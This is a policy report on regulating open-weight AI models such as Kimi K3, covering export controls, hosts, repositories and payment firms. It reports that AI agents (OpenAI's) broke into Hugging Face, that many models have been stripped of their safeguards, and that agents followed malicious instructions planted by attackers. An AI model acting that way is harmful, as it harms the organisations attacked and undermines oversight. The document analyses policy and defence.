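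Export controls apply to the supply of computing power. The November 2026 rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already did so had 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now generally need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China.

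This could make it slower and more expensive for Moonshot to train its next model or serve customers from data centres abroad, but it does not restrict copies of Kimi K3. The rule also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so Fireworks does not need a licence to run Kimi for an American software company.

The regulations can also apply when someone modifies a published model and keeps the new weights private. If an American security company trained Kimi K3 to break into industrial control systems and did not publish the result, the new weights would not qualify for the exclusion. BIS could then require a licence before the company sold them abroad. The company could avoid this control by publishing the weights, but it would then have little left to sell.

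Americans need a licence to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence work, even if they use only items that the regulations do not otherwise cover. A consultant in Texas who adapted a public copy of Kimi for Chinese military intelligence without a licence could break the law. The rule is useful for controlling people with scarce skills, but Chinese engineers could do the same work without American help.

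Cremean is more sceptical of controls on AI software. Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider whether other countries are developing it, how the control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. A control on American open-weight models would do badly on all three criteria in 2026. The leading open models are Chinese, and they would be a good substitute for American businesses that could no longer use a domestic one.

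### China's draft controls

Beijing has more direct power over what Moonshot publishes next. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, with public comment open until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is almost the reverse of the June order, which treated remote use as an export.

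The draft has three separate tests for restricting a model's core technology, and meeting any one is enough. 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) lists them:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the second test. But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so the open version would face no real restriction. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than two trillion parameters, but it would not be exempt because it is closed. China would thus copy the main feature of the Diffusion Rule by treating closed models more strictly than open ones.

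New releases are different because a model is not yet public when its developer asks to publish it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the draft offers automatic licensing for open-source releases. Exporters must already register certain transfers, although the rules are still in draft. On 22 October, an account linked to Chinese state television announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

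Automatic licensing suggests that Beijing does not intend to stop open releases now, but registration gives it a way to stop them later. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If they impose such limits, an American business that relies on Kimi could keep its current copy but might never get a better version.

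### Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List

MacCarthy recounts that in the summer of 2026 some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". One reported option was to place the Chinese developers on the Entity List.

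The Entity List restricts what people can send to a listed company, but users receive Kimi's weights from Moonshot. If Commerce listed Moonshot in the usual way, an American company that uses Kimi could keep doing most of what it does now.

| What the American company does | Would it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Runs a copy of Kimi K3 that it has already downloaded | No |
| Downloads Kimi K3 from a public repository | No |
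| Uses Kimi through an American host | No |
| Pays for Moonshot's own online service | Not for the payment, but possibly for technical information in its requests |
| Publishes a correction to the software that runs Kimi | Generally no |
| Sends Moonshot an unpublished technical improvement | Usually yes |
| Sells Moonshot American chips or servers | Yes |

Some evidence already suggests that putting a developer on the Entity List has little effect on the users of its models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department listed Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, continued to publish its weights, and in 2026 Coinbase made GLM 5.2 one of the two default models for its engineers.

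A listing could still discourage some businesses. Banks and large companies often avoid a listed supplier even where the law allows them to use it, because checking each transaction costs money and a mistake can bring penalties. A listing could also complicate the separate agreements that large hosts need under Kimi K3's licence, if those agreements involve sending technical information to Moonshot. China might also retaliate, since its commerce ministry firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

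Treasury sanctions would go further and could forbid Americans to pay Moonshot or make agreements with it. But the law behind most such sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a user could argue that published weights qualify. A user who had already downloaded the weights also might not need to deal with Moonshot again.

A third set of powers, over information technology from foreign adversaries, suits imports better. In June 2024 Commerce used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. People could legally keep using the software, but they soon stopped receiving updates, which antivirus software needs to detect new threats. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so a similar ban on Moonshot would affect existing users much less. To reduce Kimi's use substantially, Commerce would have to extend the ban to the American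 companies that host it.

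## Rules for hosts, clouds, app stores and payment firms

A ban on American hosts would affect most of Kimi's users, who buy access from a host or rent machines from a cloud company. Some also depend on an app store or a payment firm. Any of these companies could refuse to serve them. The number of users who would then lose access depends mostly on the model's size.

### How much memory a free model needs

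A model runs at full speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The memory needed in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits each, so the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. A common data-centre accelerator holds 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 needs at least 18 of them.

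Most open-weight models are much smaller. Beam, an American model, has 501 billion parameters (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), and many useful models have 30 billion or fewer.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 accelerators of 80 GB |
| Beam | 501 billion | 250 GB | 4 accelerators of 80 GB |
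| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 accelerator of 80 GB |
| A typical small model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 consumer graphics card of 24 GB |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Newer accelerators have more memory, and the computing marketplace Vast.ai notes in *Kimi K3* that one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run the model. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving many customers at once, according to the technology site Noqta.

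A user who can tolerate slow output needs less hardware. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which is 52 gigabytes of weights. A server that kept the model in ordinary memory and read it at 400 gigabytes a second could produce at most about eight tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need a day and a half to write a million tokens. Somebody planning a single serious crime might accept that delay, though few businesses would.

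### Who hosts open models

The analyst firm ABI Research lists Baseten, Fireworks AI, FriendliAI, Modular and DeepInfra among the leading companies that run models for customers, and all five are based in Northern California. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to open models through their clouds. American regulators could therefore easily reach many of the important hosts.

There are also many smaller hosts. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models through a public marketplace and found between four and 11 companies offering each one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 providers on a Chinese service at the end of 2025, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. Neither study measured how customers' traffic was divided among the hosts. In the second study's main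 comparison, five model families received 87% of requests, but each family may have had many hosts.

Customers can switch between hosts quickly, especially if they use a gateway that passes requests to the host they choose. If American hosts had to vet every customer and hosts in Singapore did not, some customers could move by changing a setting. Companies with strict rules on where their data goes would be more likely to stay.

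Hosts also affect how well a model works. In a study by He and colleagues, the same Llama model scored between 40% and 75% on a short maths test, depending on the host. One host's copy was close to normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Hosts compress models in different ways to save memory, and those that charged more did not reliably give better answers. These differences are a good reason to make hosts disclose how they have altered a model, since their customers usually cannot tell.

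A company that hosts a model has most of the powers that the developer gives up by publishing the weights. The host has much less control if it only rents out machines and the customer installs the model, because it may not know which model is running.

### Removing models from repositories

Repositories can delete a model, but other people may already have copied it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights and soon uploaded them again. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, but a mirror appeared on the same site under another account.

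Even Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, is small enough to copy. Downloading it takes a little over three hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that people also share weights through torrents, in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no company can delete it.

Removal is more useful against obscure models that few people have saved, and it makes any model harder for casual users to find. Repositories can also scan files automatically for ordinary malware, including malicious configuration files. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in widely used Hugging Face software that let such a file run an attacker's code on the computer that loaded the model. However, repositories would need expensive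 tests to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

Australia already regulates repositories through an online-safety standard, in force since December 2024, that covers platforms distributing AI models. In 2025 the regulator, eSafety, raised concerns that Australians were using models from Hugging Face to make sexual images of children. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse. It must act when it learns that someone has broken those terms, and the maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. The rule gives Hugging Face a strong reason to respond to complaints, but someone still has to notice the offending model among more than a million others.

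### Identity checks by cloud companies

Someone who wants to run a large model privately can rent accelerators from a cloud company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

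Commerce never issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks came from an older, separate order.

The proposal had two large gaps for open-weight models. First, cloud companies would have had to report the training of a model, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 does not need to train it. Second, the proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. A host that sells ready-made access to Kimi would probably not have been covered, although the cloud company that rented machines to the host would have been.

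Identity checks also show who a customer is but not what the customer intends, so they would help most after an attack, when investigators could trace rented machines to a name. An attacker could use a stolen identity or a foreign cloud, but both add cost and some risk of getting caught.

The newer American chip rule of November 2026 does require the data centres it covers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This check might catch Moonshot renting machines through a subsidiary, but an American criminal running Kimi K3 would pass it.

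### Proposals to make hosts answer for Chinese models

In 2025 the White House considered a much stricter rule for hosts, an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) attributes this to one unnamed source close to the administration. Another source told Axios that the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, using its powers over technology supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped both efforts.

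Hosts can reasonably guarantee things such as the security of their own servers or that they send no customer data to China, but not that nobody will ever trick the model. TechRepublic cites tests by NIST, the American standards institute, in which agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Whether such an attack does any damage depends largely on what the integrator or deployer lets the agent open or delete.

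Hosts also earn too little per customer to accept open-ended liability. American enterprises pay an average of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models, so a host would have to sell 77 trillion tokens to take in $10 million. A serious breach at one customer could cost more than that. Many hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models, so the order could have had the effect of a ban.

The effect would also have depended on what "host" meant. If the order covered only companies that run models for others, a large firm such as Coinbase could have moved Kimi onto its own machines, while smaller firms would have had to switch models. If it also covered private use, officials would have had to find out which models companies were running in their own data centres. Tom's Hardware notes that this is hard to monitor when the machines are offline.

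Kimi K3 revived these ideas in July 2026. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The ban's effect on each model would have depended on its licence. Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3, so they could not have offered it lawfully. Most Qwen models need no such agreement, so a host could have kept running them without dealing with Alibaba.

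The administration backed off after technology companies objected, mainly over cost and competition, and turned to making American models more competitive. TechRepublic reports that nearly 200 start-ups warned that restrictions would raise their development costs and strengthen the big sellers of closed models. Tom's Hardware prices one DeepSeek model at $0.87 per million output tokens and Anthropic's more capable Fable 5 at $50. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI from outside the government, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

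Accounts conflict over what those laboratories wanted. According to The Decoder, the Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that he did not support a ban, and Amodei also publicly opposed one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, led the campaign against restrictions.

By early December 2026, the US government had not restricted private hosting of Chinese models or put their developers on the Entity List over the distillation dispute, although a government panel had approved a listing for DeepSeek (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The bills Zhou describes would cover only government use.

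Officials were considering a milder measure in November. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that companies would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen, told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. Disclosure would be easy for such a company and might embarrass it into switching. But it would not make the model safer, and a company could not disclose a Chinese model if it did not know that its supplier had built on one.

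### App stores

An app store can remove a developer's app but can't control who uses the model's weights. After Italy's data-protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its use of personal data in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores. South Korea had downloads suspended in February, and they resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. Anyone in either country could still use DeepSeek's model through another host.

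Stores have more influence over apps that ordinary people find by browsing. "Nudify" apps and websites turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 apps that could do this in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Together the apps had more than 700 million downloads, but many were general photo editors, so most users may never have made such an image. Apple removed 28 of the apps and Google suspended others. Both companies already prohibited such apps but had not enforced their rules against these.

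### Legal action against nudify websites

Nudify websites show how well pressure on intermediaries works against businesses that already have freely available models. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, reported in 2023 that open-source image models were the main reason these services had spread. It counted 24 million visitors to 34 of them in one month.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. A court could act against these operators because they ran public websites and took payment. Some of the other operators were anonymous or abroad.

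The trade as a whole survived. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, found 85 nudify sites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. That is fewer than Graphika's 24 million, but the two counts used lists of sites and methods too different to establish a decline. Of the 85 sites, 62 used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 let users log in through Google. Most of the sites therefore depended on large American companies that could have refused to serve them.

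The services also depended on advertising. One of them, Crush, got about 90% of its visitors from Facebook and Instagram in early 2025, according to Indicator's co-founder Alexios Mantzarlis. Meta sued the company behind Crush that June to stop it from advertising. In Australia, eSafety warned a British company whose nudify services had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and the company withdrew from the country in November 2025.

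The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. It requires platforms to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request, but does not require anyone to remove the models used to make the fakes.

### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image models, and it sold credits for generating pictures on its own machines. Many of the models were small add-ons that adapt a general image generator to depict one person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the add-ons depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

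In spring 2025 payment companies pressed Civitai to restrict its content. Civitai banned several kinds of extreme material in April, but its card processor still cut it off in May. Civitai said that some payment companies regarded any AI site that allowed sexual content as high-risk, even when the content was legal and moderated. It turned to cryptocurrency and other payment methods. In the same week it banned all models of real people, citing both its payment partners and new laws such as the Take It Down Act. The payment companies contributed to this ban, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the laws.

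The ban made Civitai remove thousands of add-ons that it had tolerated for years, but users had already begun copying them. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people, many of which users had moved from Civitai. Some users had given the files uninformative names to hide them from ordinary searches and shared the locations elsewhere.

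If all 5,000 had come from the Oxford collection, they would be about a seventh of it. The other six-sevenths may still exist, because people had copies on their own computers and there were other archives. The counts also cover files, whereas the harm comes from the images people make with them. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer such images after the ban. The ban probably reduced casual use, since a visitor could no longer find a celebrity's name on Civitai and generate a picture in a minute.

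Payment firms can act within days and across borders, which courts rarely do. But they choose their targets by the risk to their own business, and the customers they drop cannot appeal to a judge. In July 2025 the game store Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including legal ones, after pressure from its payment processors. A payment firm that serves thousands of AI companies could likewise decide that uncensored open models are not worth the risk.

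## Who these rules do not reach

Civitai could delete its models of real people, but not the copies on its users' computers. A person who runs such a copy at home has no government contract to lose, no licence to renew, no insurer and no customers who might sue. Criminal law still covers what they do with the model, but the police can act only if they learn of it.

A criminal group can rent computing power under a stolen identity, or avoid the cloud by choosing a smaller model. A foreign operator that sells directly to the public is also beyond most of these rules. A hostile state can run even Kimi K3 in its own data centres without anyone's permission, and it can ignore a licence that prohibits military use.

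*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts misusers by skill, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to groups with the resources of an AI developer. Less skilled users benefit from the work of more skilled ones, because once a professional team removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, anybody can download it.

### Models without safeguards

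10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models that people had stripped of their safeguards and uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counts 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers.

These copies make the altered models hard to remove. If Hugging Face deletes an original, an average of 2.4 copies remain under other accounts, and some models are also on other repositories. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so 10a Labs thinks changes at a few redistributors would affect supply more than action against the 1,055 or more producers. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face, but repackaging is largely automated, so other accounts could probably take over.

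Altering a model has also become easier. Producers uploaded about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool automated the process and the rate rose to about 338. Models with three to eight billion parameters, which can run on a laptop, make up 41% of the collection.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier search that found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The site had flagged only 16.5% of them as unsuitable for some audiences. The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The number of users is unknown because one person or program can download a model many times.

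Both counts are approximate. 10a Labs used a language model to classify its results, and nobody checked a sample by hand. An altered model is not necessarily dangerous, since people also want them for fiction or security research. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so they still refused about a quarter.

### Evidence of crime and abuse

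10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The others could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. These figures show that people are building tools for crime, but they do not measure how many victims there have been.

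Attackers have reportedly used open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so a host could have cut off its access, but the attackers could then have run the model on their own machines.

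In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. It ran on an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Some of the best-documented attacks used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could discover this and ban the accounts because it controls the servers Claude runs on. Nobody can write a similar report about a private copy of Qwen, so published cases probably understate the role of open models in crime.

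Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The warning is reasonable because the models keep improving, so a good record for last year's models is weak evidence of what people could do with next year's.

The evidence is strongest for abuse imagery. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That count does not distinguish between open and closed models. Someone can make these images alone at home, without running a business that a city attorney could sue or a payment firm could drop.

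### How soon a home computer catches up

Hosts and cloud companies lose their influence over Kimi K3's users once a home computer can run a model that does the same things. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* that models small enough to fit on one top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier.

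For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, in December 2024. A model from LG with 32 billion parameters scored 74% in July 2025. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, so they fit easily on the card.

More recent results suggest that small models are still improving quickly. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted in August that this 27-billion-parameter model had tied with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind GLM-5.2, which is 28 times as large and came out in June. Willison runs the small model on a laptop. Artificial Analysis now gives it a score of 20, apparently because it has revised its index, so the old and new scores are not comparable.

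*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best model's index score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory had not changed. The article reads the index too literally when it calls this a 4.7-fold increase in intelligence, but the improvement is large.

These comparisons probably make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The tests also measure general ability, and a model that answers science questions well may still lose track partway through a long attack on a company's network.

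The lag in hacking matters because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. If open models stay six to seven months behind, the lag Epoch AI measured for the best open-weight model, they would match these two around October or November 2026. Models for home computers would follow some time later. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

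### Accidents and deliberate attacks

How much these gaps matter depends on who causes the harm. A regulator can usually find the company behind a faulty hiring tool, but someone who wants to spread a virus will not register, buy insurance or answer a questionnaire.

A simple calculation shows the difference. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that rules on buyers and deployers reach 90% of established deployers, weighted by the harm they cause, and cut the harm from those they reach by 60%. Reach times effect is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. For small or foreign deployers, suppose the rules reach only 30%, which gives 0.18. For deliberate misusers the figure is 0. The total reduction is each group's share of the harm times its figure, added together:

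| Who causes the harm | Reach × effect | Share of accidental harm | Reduction | Share of deliberate harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established deployers | 0.54 | 70% | 37.8 points | 5% | 2.7 points |
| Small or foreign deployers | 0.18 | 20% | 3.6 points | 15% | 2.7 points |
| Deliberate misusers | 0 | 10% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | About 41% | 100% | About 5% |

The same rules therefore cut accidental harm by about 41% and deliberate harm by about 5%. If better enforcement made the rules reach every deployer in the first two groups and work perfectly, accidental harm would fall by 90%, but deliberate harm by only 20%.

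Even 5% may be too optimistic for an attack that could kill thousands of people, because one success is enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would attempt such an attack and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the rules stopped 50 of the 1,000, the chance would still be about 61%.

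### What one more open model adds

Many defenders of open release argue that regulators should look only at a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and older open ones. Kapoor and colleagues set out this approach in 2024. If a new model only offers capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get, blocking it takes away its benefits and prevents almost no harm.

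A US Commerce Department agency reasoned in a similar way that year. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). It recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor open-weight models and to act if they became more capable.

Recent test results give this argument some support. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If attackers could use those closed models freely, GLM-5.2 would add little to their abilities.

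Attackers cannot use closed models freely, however, because the developers watch for misuse and ban accounts. An open model without safeguards should therefore be compared with a closed model that has them. Price also matters. AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

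Tse and colleagues also object that small increases in risk can add up. Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raised some risk by 5%, a regulator might approve every one as a minor change, yet the risk would have grown by 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically as well as each release.

Marginal risk is still the right thing for a government to assess when it is considering blocking a particular model, but that risk depends on the user as well as the model. A hostile state that can train its own models may gain little from a free one, while a criminal group that could never do so may gain a lot.

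### Stronger defences

Society can also protect the targets of attacks, which works regardless of who the attacker is or which model they use. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can fix flaws in their software before someone exploits them. Ball and Ramakrishnan favoured this approach for the risks that their rules on large developers would miss.

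Open models can help defend against cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and that Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

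Another interviewee, Papadatos, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 that supports this reply. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already fixed the flaws, but an attacker could still exploit them before users received the update.

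The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is for software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. AISI points out that defenders can use the strongest closed models some months before attackers can download anything similar, which gives them a short period to find and repair weaknesses.

Defences help much less against some other harms. No software update protects a child whose photograph somebody has turned into an abuse image. Amodei worries that a defence against biological attacks may take years to roll out, while screening DNA orders helps only if nearly all suppliers do it. It therefore matters more to keep the ability to cause these harms out of the weights.

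### What developers can do before they publish

The most promising way to keep a dangerous ability out of a model is to remove dangerous material from its training data. Models that have never learned a subject are much harder to retrain for misuse than models that have only learned to refuse questions about it. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% as much computing power as the training that followed, though it also removed many harmless documents.

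Filtering a model's training data can greatly reduce what it knows about biological weapons, but does little about general tendencies such as toxicity. Researchers do not yet know whether it can work for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a network is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend one. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by connecting it to a search engine. OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models was ineffective.

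Developers can also try to train safeguards that are hard to remove. Inventors of such methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of rounds of hostile retraining, but when other researchers attack them, even the best have failed within several hundred. Casper and colleagues add that thousands of rounds might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a much stronger safeguard might not stop a determined person.

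Because safeguards can fail in this way, testing the model as released is not enough. Toh and Jain point out that a safe result for the original is weak evidence about the versions other people will make from it. Before release, a developer can instead retrain its own model for misuse and measure the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, since the developer can't step in later.

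Staged release lets a developer look for problems before it publishes the weights. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 first to selected security partners, then to more users through its online service, and published the weights only after its safety tests were complete. If the partners had found something alarming, Z.ai could have withheld the weights. Z.ai helped write the framework that presents this release as an example, so the framework's account of it is not independent.

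Under that framework, a model goes straight to full release if its risks are broadly acceptable even after hostile modification. If the risks are tolerable, the developer restricts or stages the release. If the model crosses a red line, such as giving serious help with a biological attack, the developer suspends the release. The framework is voluntary, and the developer judges which category a model falls into.

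Few developers have reported taking such steps. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open language models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly, but only gpt-oss's reported tests of hostile retraining. None mentioned training the model so that its safeguards resist removal, or releasing it in stages. Developers may have taken steps they did not report, but a buyer or regulator has no way to tell. Z.ai's documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures, so the company's staged release of GLM-5.3 a year later was an improvement.

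Casper and colleagues note that private companies have limited incentives to develop better safeguards. A competitor that skips extra testing can also publish first. Governments could change these incentives by requiring the tests or paying for them.

### What controls on developers would miss

Rules on developers have gaps as large as those in rules on deployers. They don't affect weights that people have already downloaded, so a law passed tomorrow would leave every existing copy of Kimi K3 and every altered Qwen model in use. They also don't reach developers in other countries. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts how two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, took turns at the top of the open-weight rankings while a third, Alibaba, kept its strongest models closed until it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

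Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Rules on developers therefore cannot keep a capability from misusers if a developer outside their reach publishes it. If an American rule blocked the best American open model, a misuser could still download a stronger Chinese one.

Toh and Jain would go further and stop publishing the most capable models. Small models for education would remain free to download, researchers and businesses would have to register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the strongest, through a service that keeps records and can cut off their access. Developers would then keep the powers they lose when they release a model's weights. But independent researchers could no longer examine the strongest models for themselves, and the scheme would fail if one capable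 developer in a country outside it kept publishing.

Developer controls still have an advantage over any rule on deployers, because regulators do not have to find the person at home, the criminal group or the foreign operator. If a developer removes a dangerous ability before release, or does not release the model, that model gives none of them any help. Regulators have to bind only the few companies that can train a model near the frontier. The leading open publishers among those companies are in China, and Beijing could use its draft export rules to bind them.
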